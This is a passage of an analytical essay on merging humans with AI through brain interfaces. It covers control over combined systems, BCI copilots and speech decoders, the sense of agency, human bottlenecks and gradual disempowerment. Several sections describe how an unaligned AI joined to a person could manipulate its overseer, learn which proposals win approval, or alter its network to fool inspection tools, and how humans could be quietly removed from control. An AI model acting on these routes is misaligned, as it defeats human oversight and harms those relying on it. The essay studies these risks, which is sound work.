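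Goertzel is right that the values premise fails if it means that nothing may change. A better version would allow the changes that people today would accept if they understood the reasons for them. Somebody could in principle have argued a slave owner out of his views by getting him to take seriously what he already knew about the people he owned. A Parkinson's drug, however, can make a patient want to gamble compulsively without giving him any reason to. Most side effects of enhancement would also change what people want without giving them reasons, so this version of the premise would not allow them.

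Reasoning can lead to dreadful conclusions. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a superintelligent human who decides that it is wrong to bring people into existence and that the best outcome is the end of humanity. She might have reached this view by reasoning carefully from her compassion for those who suffer. People today could hardly tell whether she had made a mistake or seen something they had missed, and she could act before they worked it out.

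Past moral change was easier to check because it took generations and happened among people of roughly equal ability, who could argue with each other and sometimes abandon an experiment that had gone badly. Many changes were for the worse, but people survived to reverse many of them. An enhanced mind that thought thousands of times faster than its critics would lose most of that correction. Enhancing many people together and slowly would preserve more of it, which is close to what Goertzel favors.

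The strongest point in favour of enhancement is that it starts with a person who already has human values. niplav places possible minds on a spectrum from biological humans, through people with brain interfaces and whole brain emulations, to AI systems that only imitate people, and suggests that we should trust minds somewhat less the further they are from the human end. An emulation would share most human values at first, and would probably handle an unfamiliar situation more like a person than an imitation would. If the only choice were between a superintelligence that began as a decent person and one whose aims nobody had managed to shape, most people would reasonably choose the former.

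That comparison favours her only while she still resembles the person who was chosen, and enhancement is meant to change her greatly. Goertzel himself hopes that people will upload themselves and combine with machines, so that advanced AI stays closely connected with humanity, but he adds that this route "also provides no guarantees".

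## Who decides inside a combined human and machine system

A person could keep all their values after a merger and still make none of the decisions. The control premise is that the human part directs the whole. Kurzweil might reject the question of which part is in charge, but a practical version of it is whether the combined system would have acted differently if the biological brain had wanted something different. If it would have acted the same way, the brain isn't directing it, even if we call the whole thing one person.

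### Three grades of control

People use "control" for at least three things, which run from weak to strong:

1. Veto. The human can stop what the system is about to do.
2. Aims. The human decides what the system tries to achieve.
3. Reasoning. The human's own thinking produces the decisions.

A system can have the first without the other two. For example, a mayor might only have the power to reject the budgets her officials draw up. She can keep rejecting them, but the town needs a budget, and the officials write every version to suit themselves. If she could also tell them to put schools before roads, and they obeyed, she would be setting the aims, though she still might not be able to explain any of the figures.

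A person's ability to use a veto well also depends on how much she knows about the decision, and finding out enough to judge it may take hours. If a system made 1,000 decisions a day and each took a minute to check, checking them all would take almost 17 hours. Most people would soon approve nearly all of them without reading them.

Supporters of merging often promise that it will make people both safe from AI and superintelligent. To be safe, a person probably needs to set the AI's aims and keep a veto in case something goes wrong. Becoming superintelligent requires the third grade as well, because someone who only sets the aims is no cleverer than before.

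Musk's picture fits the second grade best. *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy* (Bashkansky, 2026) quotes a 2017 interview in which he said the AI would relate to a person's cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a group of older brain structures involved in emotion and drives. In this picture, the older part supplies the wants and the cleverer part works out how to satisfy them. niplav calls the comparison leaky, because the limbic system is not best described as an agent that is more intelligent than the cortex and has different goals. Even in the brain, the cleverer part doesn't always serve the older one, as when people diet or use contraception.

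### If the added AI has aims

Suppose that what joins the brain is an AI that plans and acts. It is either aligned or it isn't.

An aligned AI would already do what a person intends when they type at a keyboard. Connecting it to the brain might make it faster or more pleasant to use, but someone would already have made it safe by other means.

If the AI isn't aligned, joining it to a human brain could make matters worse. niplav argues that an AI pursuing its own goal has a reason to remove any human who can interfere with its actions or change its aims, since almost any goal is easier to reach without interference. A merged human would be able to interfere in this way. The AI would also have unusually good access to the person, so it might not need violence. It could learn which proposals the person tends to approve and how to word the rest to win approval.

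This half of the dilemma depends on what the AI is like. niplav assumes that AI systems are maximizers, meaning that they pursue a single goal as far as possible, and concedes that merging might help with other kinds of system. Today's language models don't obviously maximize anything. But any AI with fairly steady aims, and enough foresight to see that someone may frustrate them, has some reason to get around that person. It is hard to know in advance how strongly it would act on that reason.

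Alignment also comes in degrees, and an interface might help with an AI that is nearly aligned. niplav suggests that a connected person could follow the AI's reasoning as it happens and spot undesirable thoughts. This would improve safety, but the person would still be a supervisor, only with a better view, and the supervision would work only while that view was accurate. niplav also warns that an AI that understood the inspection tools could change its own network to make the tools display something designed to sway the person using them.

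### Adding a faculty instead

A supporter of merging can try to escape the dilemma by saying that the machine would only add a faculty, like memory or eyesight. A larger memory has no goals, so it would not try to get around its owner. This is a good answer for many additions, including faster arithmetic and a sense of magnetic north.

Planning is harder. Chess programs show that superhuman planning doesn't require wider goals, but chess has exact rules and an exact definition of winning. Suppose a man asks his added planner to sell his late mother's house by spring. Someone has to decide whether to mention the damp in the cellar, how hard to press a young couple who love the house, and what to do about his sister, who wants to keep it. These are decisions about what matters. If he makes them all himself, the plan can move only as fast as he does. If the planner makes them, it acts on priorities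 that came from its training and is in practice an agent working for him.

Engineers could build a more limited planner that draws up plans when he asks and then stops. With no projects of its own to continue, it would be less likely to resist being overruled. That removes much of the danger, but he would still have to read the plans, and like the mayor he would see only those the planner produced. niplav mentions the opposite division of labour, in which people with interfaces do the long-term planning and leave the short-term work to the AI. Humans would then still set the long-term aims, but the plans would be only as good as an augmented human could make them.

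Kurzweil's blank digital neurons would start with neither aims nor abilities. They would learn at the owner's pace if the owner's experience trained them, and they would acquire dispositions along with skills if engineers trained them on other data. Starting with blank neurons therefore works best for keeping out other aims when the addition is modest, and works less well as the added part takes on more of the judgement that makes superintelligence worth having.

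### Copilots that guess the goal

Engineers at the University of California, Los Angeles have built a small working example of shared control. Brain signals recorded through the skull are noisy, so it is hard to steer anything with them. *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (UCLA Samueli, 2025) describes how Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and their colleagues added an AI "co-pilot" that works out what the user is trying to reach and helps them reach it. They tested it on three people without motor impairments and one man paralysed from the waist down.

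In the first task, the participants moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. The copilot used the decoded brain signal and the positions of the cursor and targets to infer which target the user wanted, and helped steer. According to This Life Mag's *An AI Copilot Quadrupled the Performance of This Wearable Brain-Reading Device* (2025), the copilot doubled the success rate of the healthy participants and quadrupled that of the paralysed man. In the second task, the participants used a robotic arm to move four blocks to marked places on a table, while a camera showed the copilot where everything was. The paralysed man could not complete this task with the interface alone, but with the copilot he succeeded 93 percent of the time. UCLA Samueli gives his time as about six and a half minutes.

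The bioengineer Eduardo Fernández cautions in Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis* (2025) that the study had only one patient and did not try to simulate everyday activities. He explains that the method works because the movements needed to reach a known goal are often much the same each time, so software can fill them in. He thinks the AI does this without taking control away from the user. Mark Cook of the University of Melbourne was more worried, and told *Nature* that such systems could "override or misinterpret user intent".

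Fernández seems right about these tasks. The user sets the aim and the machine helps carry it out, much as a taxi driver does for a passenger. Choosing one of eight equally likely targets takes only 3 bits, and the copilot can help with the rest. But the engineers drew up the list of possible aims. A copilot designed only for those targets would presumably hinder a user who wanted to leave the cursor in an empty corner of the screen. A high success rate also doesn't show how much the user contributed. One way to check is to replace the brain signal with random noise, because any remaining success comes from the copilot.

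In the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025), Lee says more general models could greatly expand the copilot's ability to infer intent. A user choosing among eight targets on a screen can see a wrong guess at once, but a wrong guess about what somebody wants to do with their savings could go unnoticed for years.

Designers also have to choose how user and machine share control. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2020) report in *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* that control usually switches back and forth between the two, and that earlier studies found this frustrated users and weakened their sense of being in charge. Designers can instead blend both sets of commands continuously. This is probably more pleasant for users, but it removes the moment at which they could notice that the robot had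 taken over.

### Who writes the sentence

Speech decoders are for people who can no longer talk. A device records brain activity while the person tries to speak, and software estimates which words fit the recording. The recording rarely settles the matter, so a language model adds an estimate of how likely each sentence is in the first place. The software combines the two:

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words).

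Suppose a woman tries to say "I feel bitter". The signal favours "bitter" over "better" by three to one, but the language model rates "I feel better" as nine times likelier. The combined odds are three to one for "better", so that is what appears on the screen. (The numbers are invented.)

Usually the language model corrects real errors, so the output is closer to what she meant. But its mistakes tend towards what people normally say and are phrased fluently, so a listener can't notice them. *Use of Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces in Pediatric Neurosurgery* warns that decoding errors could change the meaning of what a patient intended to say, and asks whether the AI and its designer should share the responsibility. If she can read and correct the sentence before anyone else sees it, it seems fair to call it hers, largely because she could have rejected it.

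One Neuralink patient uses the chatbot Grok to help draft his messages, This Life Mag reports. Grok suggests wording and he approves it. Executives have long signed letters drafted by their secretaries, and we still treat those letters as the executives' own, at least when they read them before signing.

Bashkansky imagines doing without that pause. In July 2026 Bashkansky left OpenAI for Conduit, a start-up that trains models to turn brain recordings taken from outside the skull into text. The essay announcing the move includes a story set in 2027, in which the narrator puts on a headband and looks over an AI agent's work, confused by the labels on a plot, annoyed by the style of a paragraph and curious about the symbols in some equations. Conduit's model turns these "vague thoughts" into written commands, including one to relabel the plot and add a simple description of each line. It sends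 the commands automatically every ten seconds, and the agent passes each one to a subagent. When the narrator merely wonders whether a mathematical technique might be useful, another subagent starts work on that.

The narrator was confused by a plot but gave no command, and might have wanted new labels, a different plot or another five seconds to look at it. The model chose new labels by drawing on the kinds of things the narrator might say. A speech decoder fills in the words for something a person is trying to say, but this model also decided what the narrator wanted done. Later the narrator made coffee and briefly thought about lunch with a job candidate. The agent decided it would be prudent to update a chart for the occasion, supplying both the aim and the plan.

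With automatic sending, the narrator can veto an action only after it has happened. That is harmless for a chart, which the narrator can change back, but it would matter for a payment or an angry message. People have many thoughts they would never act on, and letting most of them go is a large part of ordinary self-control.

By 2030 in the story, AI companies train their models to take encoded brain signals directly, without first turning them into text. The narrator can then send mental images, but no longer has a written command to read and reject. Bashkansky sees the technology as a way for AI to empower people rather than replace them, and calls the story optimistic but highly plausible. Conduit's current decoder is much more limited. Bashkansky compares its stage of development to that of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. He says its accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of the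 hours of data, so each equal gain requires multiplying the data by the same factor.

### Feeling in control

People might notice if a machine began to make their decisions. Psychologists call the feeling of causing and controlling one's own actions the sense of agency, and several experiments have tested how well it matches actual control.

In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) trained 15 healthy people to move a cursor left or right by imagining clasping their left or right hand. The researchers then interfered with the cursor. After each trial the participants said whether they had felt in control of it.

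| What the cursor did | Trials in which people felt in control |
|---|---|
| Followed the decoded brain signal at once | 84% |
| Followed it after 3.75 seconds | 58% |
| Moved the opposite way | 20 to 34%, depending on the delay |
| Moved at random | 39% |

On average, people claimed control of the random cursor in more than a third of trials, even though their brain activity had no influence on it. Individuals varied widely, but they tended to claim control when the cursor happened to move as they had intended. They mostly denied controlling the reversed cursor, although their own signals were driving it. After the researchers accounted for what people saw, how well people had produced the right brain activity explained almost none of the remaining differences. A distortion that happened to correct a badly controlled movement could even increase the feeling of control. A copilot makes such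 corrections on purpose, so its users may feel more in control as the machine does more of the work.

These participants were beginners using a noisy interface, and they could see the movement but not feel it. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reports on an expert user, a man with tetraplegia whose implant decoded the hand movements he attempted. Electrical stimulation of his muscles then moved his real hand, while a screen showed him a virtual one. He consistently said that he had generated the movement when both hands did what the implant had decoded, and that he had not when both did the opposite. His answers were hard to predict from the feedback only when one hand made the decoded movement and the other did the opposite. An experienced user can apparently judge well when the feedback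 is clear, though this was one man making simple movements.

Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, also found that people who had less control over a robotic hand felt less control. So the feeling of control is informative, but people are easily fooled when someone manipulates the results. Bashford and Mehring (2016), in *Ownership and Agency of an Independent Supernumerary Hand*, gave people the impression that they were moving a virtual extra hand through a brain interface. The interface was fake, and the hand made the correct movement 80 percent of the time regardless of their brain activity. *Mine Works Better*, a study of brain interfaces in virtual reality, describes another experiment, in which people rated their agency over a robot's movements at 3.1 out of 7 when 80 percent of their attempts worked. When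 the experimenters added fake successes to bring the rate to 90 percent, the rating rose to 4.6.

Users also make mistakes about blame. *What is it like to use a BCI?* (Kögel, Jox and Friedrich, 2020) reports interviews with nine people who had tried brain interfaces for medical reasons. One man said he got cross with himself when the device carried out a wrong command, because he assumed he hadn't concentrated. Another took the blame because a computer "doesn't do this on purpose", but when describing a day with noisy building work outside, he spoke of errors that had occurred rather than mistakes he had made. A third felt responsible for what he did voluntarily but not quite responsible for the system's errors. The second man's reasoning suits a simple device, but with an AI that had its own aims, it could lead him to blame himself for something the AI had done on purpose.

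Other people may hold users responsible anyway. The editorial *Understanding Technology, Changing the World* reports strong support for this in a German survey, while users seem inclined to deny responsibility for actions that fail or do harm. According to the review *Ethical aspects of brain computer interfaces*, some ethicists compare the user to the owner of a dog. The comparison may make sense as a legal rule, since somebody has to pay for the damage, but we hold owners responsible because dogs do things their owners didn't decide.

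### Writing to the brain and depending on a company

The copilots and speech decoders only read from the brain. Merging would probably also require writing to it, and what a device wrote could affect the judgement a person needs to use a veto. niplav points out that people have had long practice in resisting manipulation through speech, but nothing has prepared the brain to resist manipulation of its neurons. Restricting the device to a few bits and a few regions would make it less useful, and might not be enough, because the brain doesn't divide neatly into modules. A device that can only read avoids this danger, though an AI could still learn a great deal about human psychology from it.

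Bertoni and colleagues also found that when the sight and the feel of the hand disagreed, the timing of a brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement helped predict whether the man would say he had caused it. This is only a correlation. But if the rhythm helps produce the feeling of agency, a device that altered it might one day make people feel they had decided something when they hadn't.

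Outsiders could also interfere with an implant connected to remote computers, by attacking those computers, the wireless link or any software update. Engineers can reduce the risk, for instance by building limits on stimulation into the hardware. They can also give the user an off switch that no software can override, though it is little help to someone who can no longer manage without the device.

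The company that runs the device may have more power over it than any intruder. The main example in *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) is Patient R, a woman whose implant predicted her epileptic seizures. It was removed without her agreement, and she described losing "a part of me". Consent forms for trials may say that surgeons will remove the device when the study ends, and people sign them before they know what it is like to live with one. Zhao and Lin argue that people who come to depend on an implant should get to decide again, and that leaving a study should not automatically mean giving up the device. They don't claim that every user becomes so attached, and they rely on a small number of cases. The issue is becoming more pressing because in March 2026 China approved what they describe as the first invasive brain interface for clinical use anywhere.

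Patient R lost a warning system, but someone with Kurzweil's cloud extension could lose most of their mind if the operator went bankrupt or cancelled the service, because that part would be kept on the operator's computers. The operator could also change it overnight with an update. If the operator changed its terms, the user could refuse them only by giving up most of their mind, so in practice the operator would hold the stronger veto.

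### Tools that are already part of us

In their 1998 paper *The Extended Mind*, Chalmers and his fellow philosopher Andy Clark argue that minds already extend beyond the skull. They imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as a woman named Inga recalls it from memory. He always has the notebook with him, can consult it easily, and trusts it automatically. Clark and Chalmers conclude that the address in the notebook is one of Otto's beliefs even before he looks it up, as the address in Inga's memory is one of hers.

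Many philosophers reject this conclusion, but supporters of merging can reasonably use it. If a notebook can be part of a mind, a well-made implant surely can, and so perhaps can an AI. Zhao and Lin use the same idea to explain why removing an implant may be more serious than taking away a tool. The idea gives some support to the connection premise and suggests that the boundary of the skull matters less than critics of merging sometimes assume.

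Counting a device as part of a person's mind doesn't show that the person is in control. Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease in "The Extended Mind", directs his notebook because he wrote it. If his landlord secretly added entries in Otto's handwriting, Otto would still carry the notebook everywhere, consult it easily and trust it, and he would go wherever the landlord wanted. Things inside the skull can also be part of a person without being under their control, as some Parkinson's patients found when they gambled compulsively.

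On Clark and Chalmers's account, a device becomes part of the mind partly because the person trusts it enough to stop checking it, but a person who stops checking gives up most of the value of a veto. People usually have good reason not to check their own memories at every step, because memories can be wrong but don't have purposes of their own. It would be just as sensible to stop checking an AI if somebody had already aligned it.

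## Whether competition would leave the human part in place

Merged humans might keep full control of their AI parts and still have to share the world with AI systems that have no human part. Companies and governments could choose between merged humans and these systems. The competition premise is that the systems would not displace merged humans. Machines keep getting faster while brains do not, which is the main reason to doubt this premise.

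### The human as the slow step

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, considers merging human and machine into a cyborg as one of several ways people might control an advanced AI. He grants that cyborgs may have an advantage at first, while their artificial parts are narrow tools. But as the AI improves and the brain stays the same, he expects the human part to become "nothing but a bottleneck". He thinks it will eventually drop out of joint control, "either explicitly or at least implicitly", because it can't keep up and has nothing to offer a superintelligence.

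Explicit removal would mean disconnecting the human. Implicit removal, in which the human stays connected but loses control, is harder to notice. Yampolskiy illustrates different kinds of control with a self-driving car whose passenger might ask it to stop. In the most extreme case, the car stops at a gym without being asked, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout. The passenger is still in the car but no longer has any say in where it goes.

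niplav describes the point at which this starts to happen. While the AI is weaker than the person at a task, the AI limits what the pair can do. Once it is better than people at most of what the task requires, the person becomes the limit. Part of the delay comes from translation, since the AI may use concepts that have no human equivalent and would have to explain them to its partner. niplav concludes that AI systems with no human part might outcompete such pairs.

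The delay could be serious. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 5 spent on a person's decisions and 95 on work that a machine could do 100 times faster. With the machine, those 95 days shrink to just under one, but the person's 5 days remain, so the project takes about 6 days. An AI that could also make the person's decisions 100 times faster would finish in one day.

In general, if a share h of the work must pass through the human and the rest runs s times faster, the whole project runs

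1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much a program gains when only part of it speeds up. As s grows, (1 − h)/s shrinks towards zero and the gain approaches 1/h. With h at 5 percent, the gain can never exceed 20, however fast the machine becomes.

A brain interface could shorten the human's steps. If it made them ten times faster, the first h in the formula would become h/10, and the limit would rise to 200. The table shows how much faster the whole project would go when h is 5 percent. Its last column assumes that the AI can do the human's share as well as the human can.

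| Speed of the machine's work | With a human | With a human whose steps are 10 times faster | With no human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 times | 16.8 | 69 | 100 |
| 1,000 times | 19.6 | 168 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 times | 20.0 | 196 | 10,000 |

On these figures, the interface is well worth having, because it makes the pair about four times as fast when the machine works 100 times faster than a person. But it only delays the problem, since the pair still falls behind a machine working alone once the machine is more than ten times as fast as a person. The assumption that the interface makes the human's steps ten times faster may also be generous. The measured speed of human thought would allow a speedup of only about four times, which would limit the pair to 80 times the speed of a person.

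Employers could also speed up work by giving the human less to do. In the example with no interface and a machine that works 100 times faster, making the machine another ten times faster raises the overall gain from 16.8 to 19.6. Halving the human's share of the work instead raises it to 28.8, with no loss of quality if the AI makes those decisions just as well. A company could do this repeatedly without deciding to remove anybody. This is probably the most likely form of implicit removal, and it doesn't require an AI that aims to remove its human partner.

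### What the formula leaves out

A manager could review one project while the machines carry out the next, so the machines don't have to sit idle. But she still has to spend 5 days on each project, so she can handle at most 73 a year, even if the machines could finish thousands.

The human's share may also shrink because the projects get bigger. An architect's five days of sketching might produce a house today and a whole town with better machines. That would keep her competitive without her having to think any faster. But each of her decisions would cover much more, and the machine would settle almost everything about how the town's residents lived.

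Some steps are slow no matter who does them. If a fifth of a project's time is spent waiting for cells to grow or concrete to set, an AI working alone can't make the project more than 5 times faster. Adding a person whose decisions take up another 1 percent lowers that limit to about 4.8. An employer would hardly notice the difference, so people might keep their role for much longer in medicine or construction than in software.

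Most importantly, the formula leaves out quality. It counts the human's work only as a delay, but a person who prevents one disaster in every hundred projects could be worth waiting for. The objection therefore also depends on the claim that human judgement will stop improving the results. Yampolskiy asserts this about superintelligence, but nobody can test that claim yet. There is evidence, though, about people working with machines that outperform them at a particular task.

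### When the machine is the stronger partner

Chess is the best-known case. In 1998, a year after losing to the computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match in which he and his opponent could each consult a chess program. People came to call these human-computer teams centaurs. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won an online tournament open to any combination of people and machines, ahead of grandmasters who had computers of their own. Kasparov attributed their success to a better way of working with the programs.

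The advantage did not last, because programs improved until people had very little left to correct. A grandmaster who overrules a top program today is usually making a mistake. It is hard to say exactly when the human stopped helping, partly because few tournaments of this kind still take place. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. However, chess is an unusually favourable case for machines because its rules are exact.

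Researchers have since run many experiments on other tasks. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in standard deviations so that results from different tasks could be compared. A difference of 0.5 means that the average result in the better group beats about 69 percent of results in the other. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

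The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One study in the analysis found both. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. In almost all the experiments a person made the final decision, and the researchers suspect that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

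Creating something, such as a text or an image, looked more promising than choosing between options. The combination beat the better partner by 0.19 on creative tasks, though this could have been chance. As *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out, most of these experiments used simple classifiers and predate the strongest language models, so the results may not apply to people working with current systems.

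In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeat their earlier analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. They cover 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the most unusual ones. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

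*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly how much people can add. More than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered questions about general knowledge, long documents and deception, among other things. The model answered 68.9 percent correctly, and the majority answer among the people was right 49.9 percent of the time. The researchers then chose between the two answers based on how confident each side was, which raised the score to 69.3 percent, 0.4 points above the model alone.

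A larger gain was possible, because on 8.9 percent of the questions the model was wrong and the people were right. Someone who always knew which to believe would have scored about 78 percent. But the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was little help in deciding which to believe. The researchers also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, for the questions on which it was least sure. On these questions, people's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, slightly above the model's 37.7. Most of the improvement came from people adopting correct suggestions, and they did not get significantly better at catching the model's mistakes.

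*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions about new business ventures. Combining the best human forecaster's predictions with those of the best model did no better than using the model alone. But the forecasters and models worked separately, and might have done better if they had discussed the cases.

These studies have limitations. Xu and her colleagues recruited ordinary members of the public online, and experts might have caught more errors. All the questions had known answers, which leaves out decisions that depend on what people want. The experiments also tested people and AI as separate parties, without a brain interface, so a supporter of merging could reply that they tell us little about a single mind. That reply is fair in Kurzweil's case, because he doesn't have a human supervisor in mind. But his proposal also has a slow part, the biological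 neurons, which he expects to make up a tiny fraction of the whole. If they come to add nothing, the enlarged mind could bypass them, just as a company bypasses a slow manager. Whether anyone would have lost out then depends on whether the rest of that mind is still the person.

The experiments are also discouraging about the long run. Human-AI combinations did best when the human was the stronger partner, and humans would by definition be stronger than a superintelligence at few tasks.

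The making of *AutoAnalysis* is itself an example of people taking a smaller part. The three researchers chose the question, wrote the rules in advance and built the system. AI agents then screened 15,495 records, assessed 2,403 papers in more detail and extracted the numbers from 420. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, about 0.5 percent of the work. An AI from a different company also checked samples and agreed with the first agents on 90 percent of the screening decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues call their checks small and say that larger independent ones are needed. Nobody forced them to hand over so much, but reading thousands of papers would have taken people a very long time, and the analysis is supposed to update itself as new studies appear.

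### Uploads for hire

Uploading could remove the biological limit, because the human's steps would run on a computer and could speed up as computers did. Yampolskiy mentions this possibility in a footnote, though he thinks it would replace humanity with essentially a different species. Even a fast upload might not be able to compete with AI. It has to run a whole human brain to do a job, including the parts that deal with balance and hunger, whereas engineers can build an AI that has only what the job needs.

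Uploads would also have to compete with each other, and they would be easy to copy. The economist Robin Hanson worked out what might follow in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) summarises. In his scenario, uploads form an extremely productive economy that is too fast for ordinary people to compete in, and competition fills it mostly with short-lived copies of a few exceptionally productive individuals.

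If people could be uploaded, an employer who needed a thousand accountants could run a thousand copies of the best one, and the second-best might find no work. Wages would also tend to fall until they barely covered the cost of running the computer, because somebody could profit by starting another copy whenever an upload earned more than that. An employer might even prefer to make new copies of a well-rested original each morning and delete them at night.

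This future would satisfy the competition premise in a narrow sense, because minds that began as human would still be doing the work. But nearly everyone who uploaded to keep a place in the world would have lost it to a handful of others, and even those few would have kept theirs only in the sense that their copies had work. Governments could limit copying, but their countries' uploads would then have to compete with uploads from countries without limits.

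Bostrom goes further in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that uploads might outsource more and more of their thinking to specialised programs. An uploaded lawyer might buy a program that reads contracts better than she does, and later others that negotiate, plan her day and decide which clients to accept. Each purchase would make her more competitive, and a rival who refused to buy such programs would lose business. In the end the programs may do everything, and she may have given up all the parts of herself that made her life worth living.

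Unlike the artificial neurons in gradual replacement, the lawyer's programs don't duplicate what they replace. Their makers would have no reason to reproduce whatever in her brain made her conscious or fond of her friends. The worst case Bostrom imagines is a civilisation full of marvels with nobody who can enjoy them, which he compares to a Disneyland with no children. He raises this as a possibility, not a forecast. A mind organised like a human one may prove efficient at getting work done, but we have no strong reason to count on it.

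### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues apply similar reasoning to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people's interests because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and because neither can function without people. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

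AI that did most of this work better and more cheaply would gradually remove the second reason. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to companies that didn't. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies would have less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. All of this could happen without any AI rebelling, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

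Kulveit and his colleagues also doubt that one institution could protect people from the others. If the state taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people would depend completely on a state that no longer depended on them.

Kulveit and his colleagues draw their main historical evidence from countries that live on oil revenue, where governments can often ignore the public. Norway is one exception. It earns a great deal from oil and is a healthy democracy, though it was one before it found the oil, so good institutions may survive for a long time if they are in place before the money arrives. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like theirs for assuming that technology will advance without interruption. The objection is reasonable, because a society where millions were losing their income might well stop the process by voting or rioting. Kulveit and his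 colleagues agree that people can still intervene, but they expect this to become harder as AI takes over more of the economy and the police.

Merging would make people productive again, but their bargaining power with institutions would depend on how much of the combined system's work came from the human part. Suppose a merged engineer can do as much as a hundred ordinary engineers, but an AI without a human part can do as much as 99. An employer would have little reason to pay her for more than the last one percent of her output. If the AI alone could do as much as 101, she would have nothing to bargain with, even though she was far more capable than any engineer alive today.

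### Rules, property and extra brain tissue

Competition removes people only where the rules allow it. Chess programs have been better than people for decades, yet human chess is thriving, because tournaments forbid players from using them and audiences want to watch people play. The law could similarly require a human judge in every trial or a human signature on every large payment. Including a person wouldn't put any competitor at a disadvantage if all of them had to do it.

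Kulveit and his colleagues include mandatory human oversight among their proposals but regard such limits mostly as stopgaps, because the more a rule costs, the more people gain by evading it. In the 100-day project example, a company that kept its human would need six days to do what a company abroad could do in one, and it would probably lobby hard for an exemption. It could also comply in name only by employing someone to approve whatever the AI proposed. International agreement would reduce the pressure. A rule would also last longer if people valued human involvement for its own sake, as chess audiences do, though they would still need the money and the votes to insist on it.

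People might also live well without being productive, by owning the machines. Pensioners already live partly on shares in companies they have never worked for. Kulveit and his colleagues accept that people could remain rich in this way while losing influence. Suppose people start with half of all wealth and theirs grows by 5 percent a year, because they spend much of what they earn, while the rest grows by 20 percent. After thirty years they would be more than four times as rich as before, but would own less than 2 percent of the total. (These growth rates are invented.)

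They would then depend on the owners of the other 98 percent to respect their property. Kulveit and his colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who points to England's landed aristocrats, who began the industrial revolution in a very strong position and still lost power to the new industrialists. The example is also somewhat reassuring, since many aristocratic families stayed wealthy for generations after losing their political dominance. But the aristocrats were dealing with other humans, who had their own reasons to want secure property.

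If ownership is enough to protect people, it protects those who never merged just as well. A supporter of merging who relies on ownership therefore can't also argue that people who stay as they are will lose their place, which is one of the main reasons given for merging.

The remaining reply is that the human part could grow too. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, compares three ways of adding capacity to a brain: using a brain-machine interface, attaching brain organoids (pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells), and combining the two. Kitamura assumes that AI's abilities grow exponentially and asks which method could keep up.

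A brain interface can connect a person to any amount of computing power, but Kitamura argues that any thinking that determines whether a person really consents to something has to happen in that person's own brain. The brain can exchange information with the machine only as fast as it can process it, so there is a fixed limit to how much a person with an interface can meaningfully agree to. Kitamura concludes that once AI passes that limit, a brain interface alone is not enough. This argument resembles the slow-step objection, applied to consent.

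Extra brain tissue raises the limit because Kitamura counts it as part of the person's brain. But a larger organoid carries a greater risk of changing who the person is, so Kitamura favours the combination, which needs less added tissue for the same total capacity. On this model, people with both could keep up with AI indefinitely.

That conclusion follows almost entirely from Kitamura's two assumptions: that tissue can be added without limit, given good enough engineering and enough resources, and that more tissue means more capacity. The evidence on the speed of human thought gives some reason to doubt the second assumption, since people already have far more neurons than their slow central stage seems able to use. Kitamura also acknowledges that work on connecting organoids to interfaces is at an early stage, and that connecting both to a human brain remains a challenge for future research.

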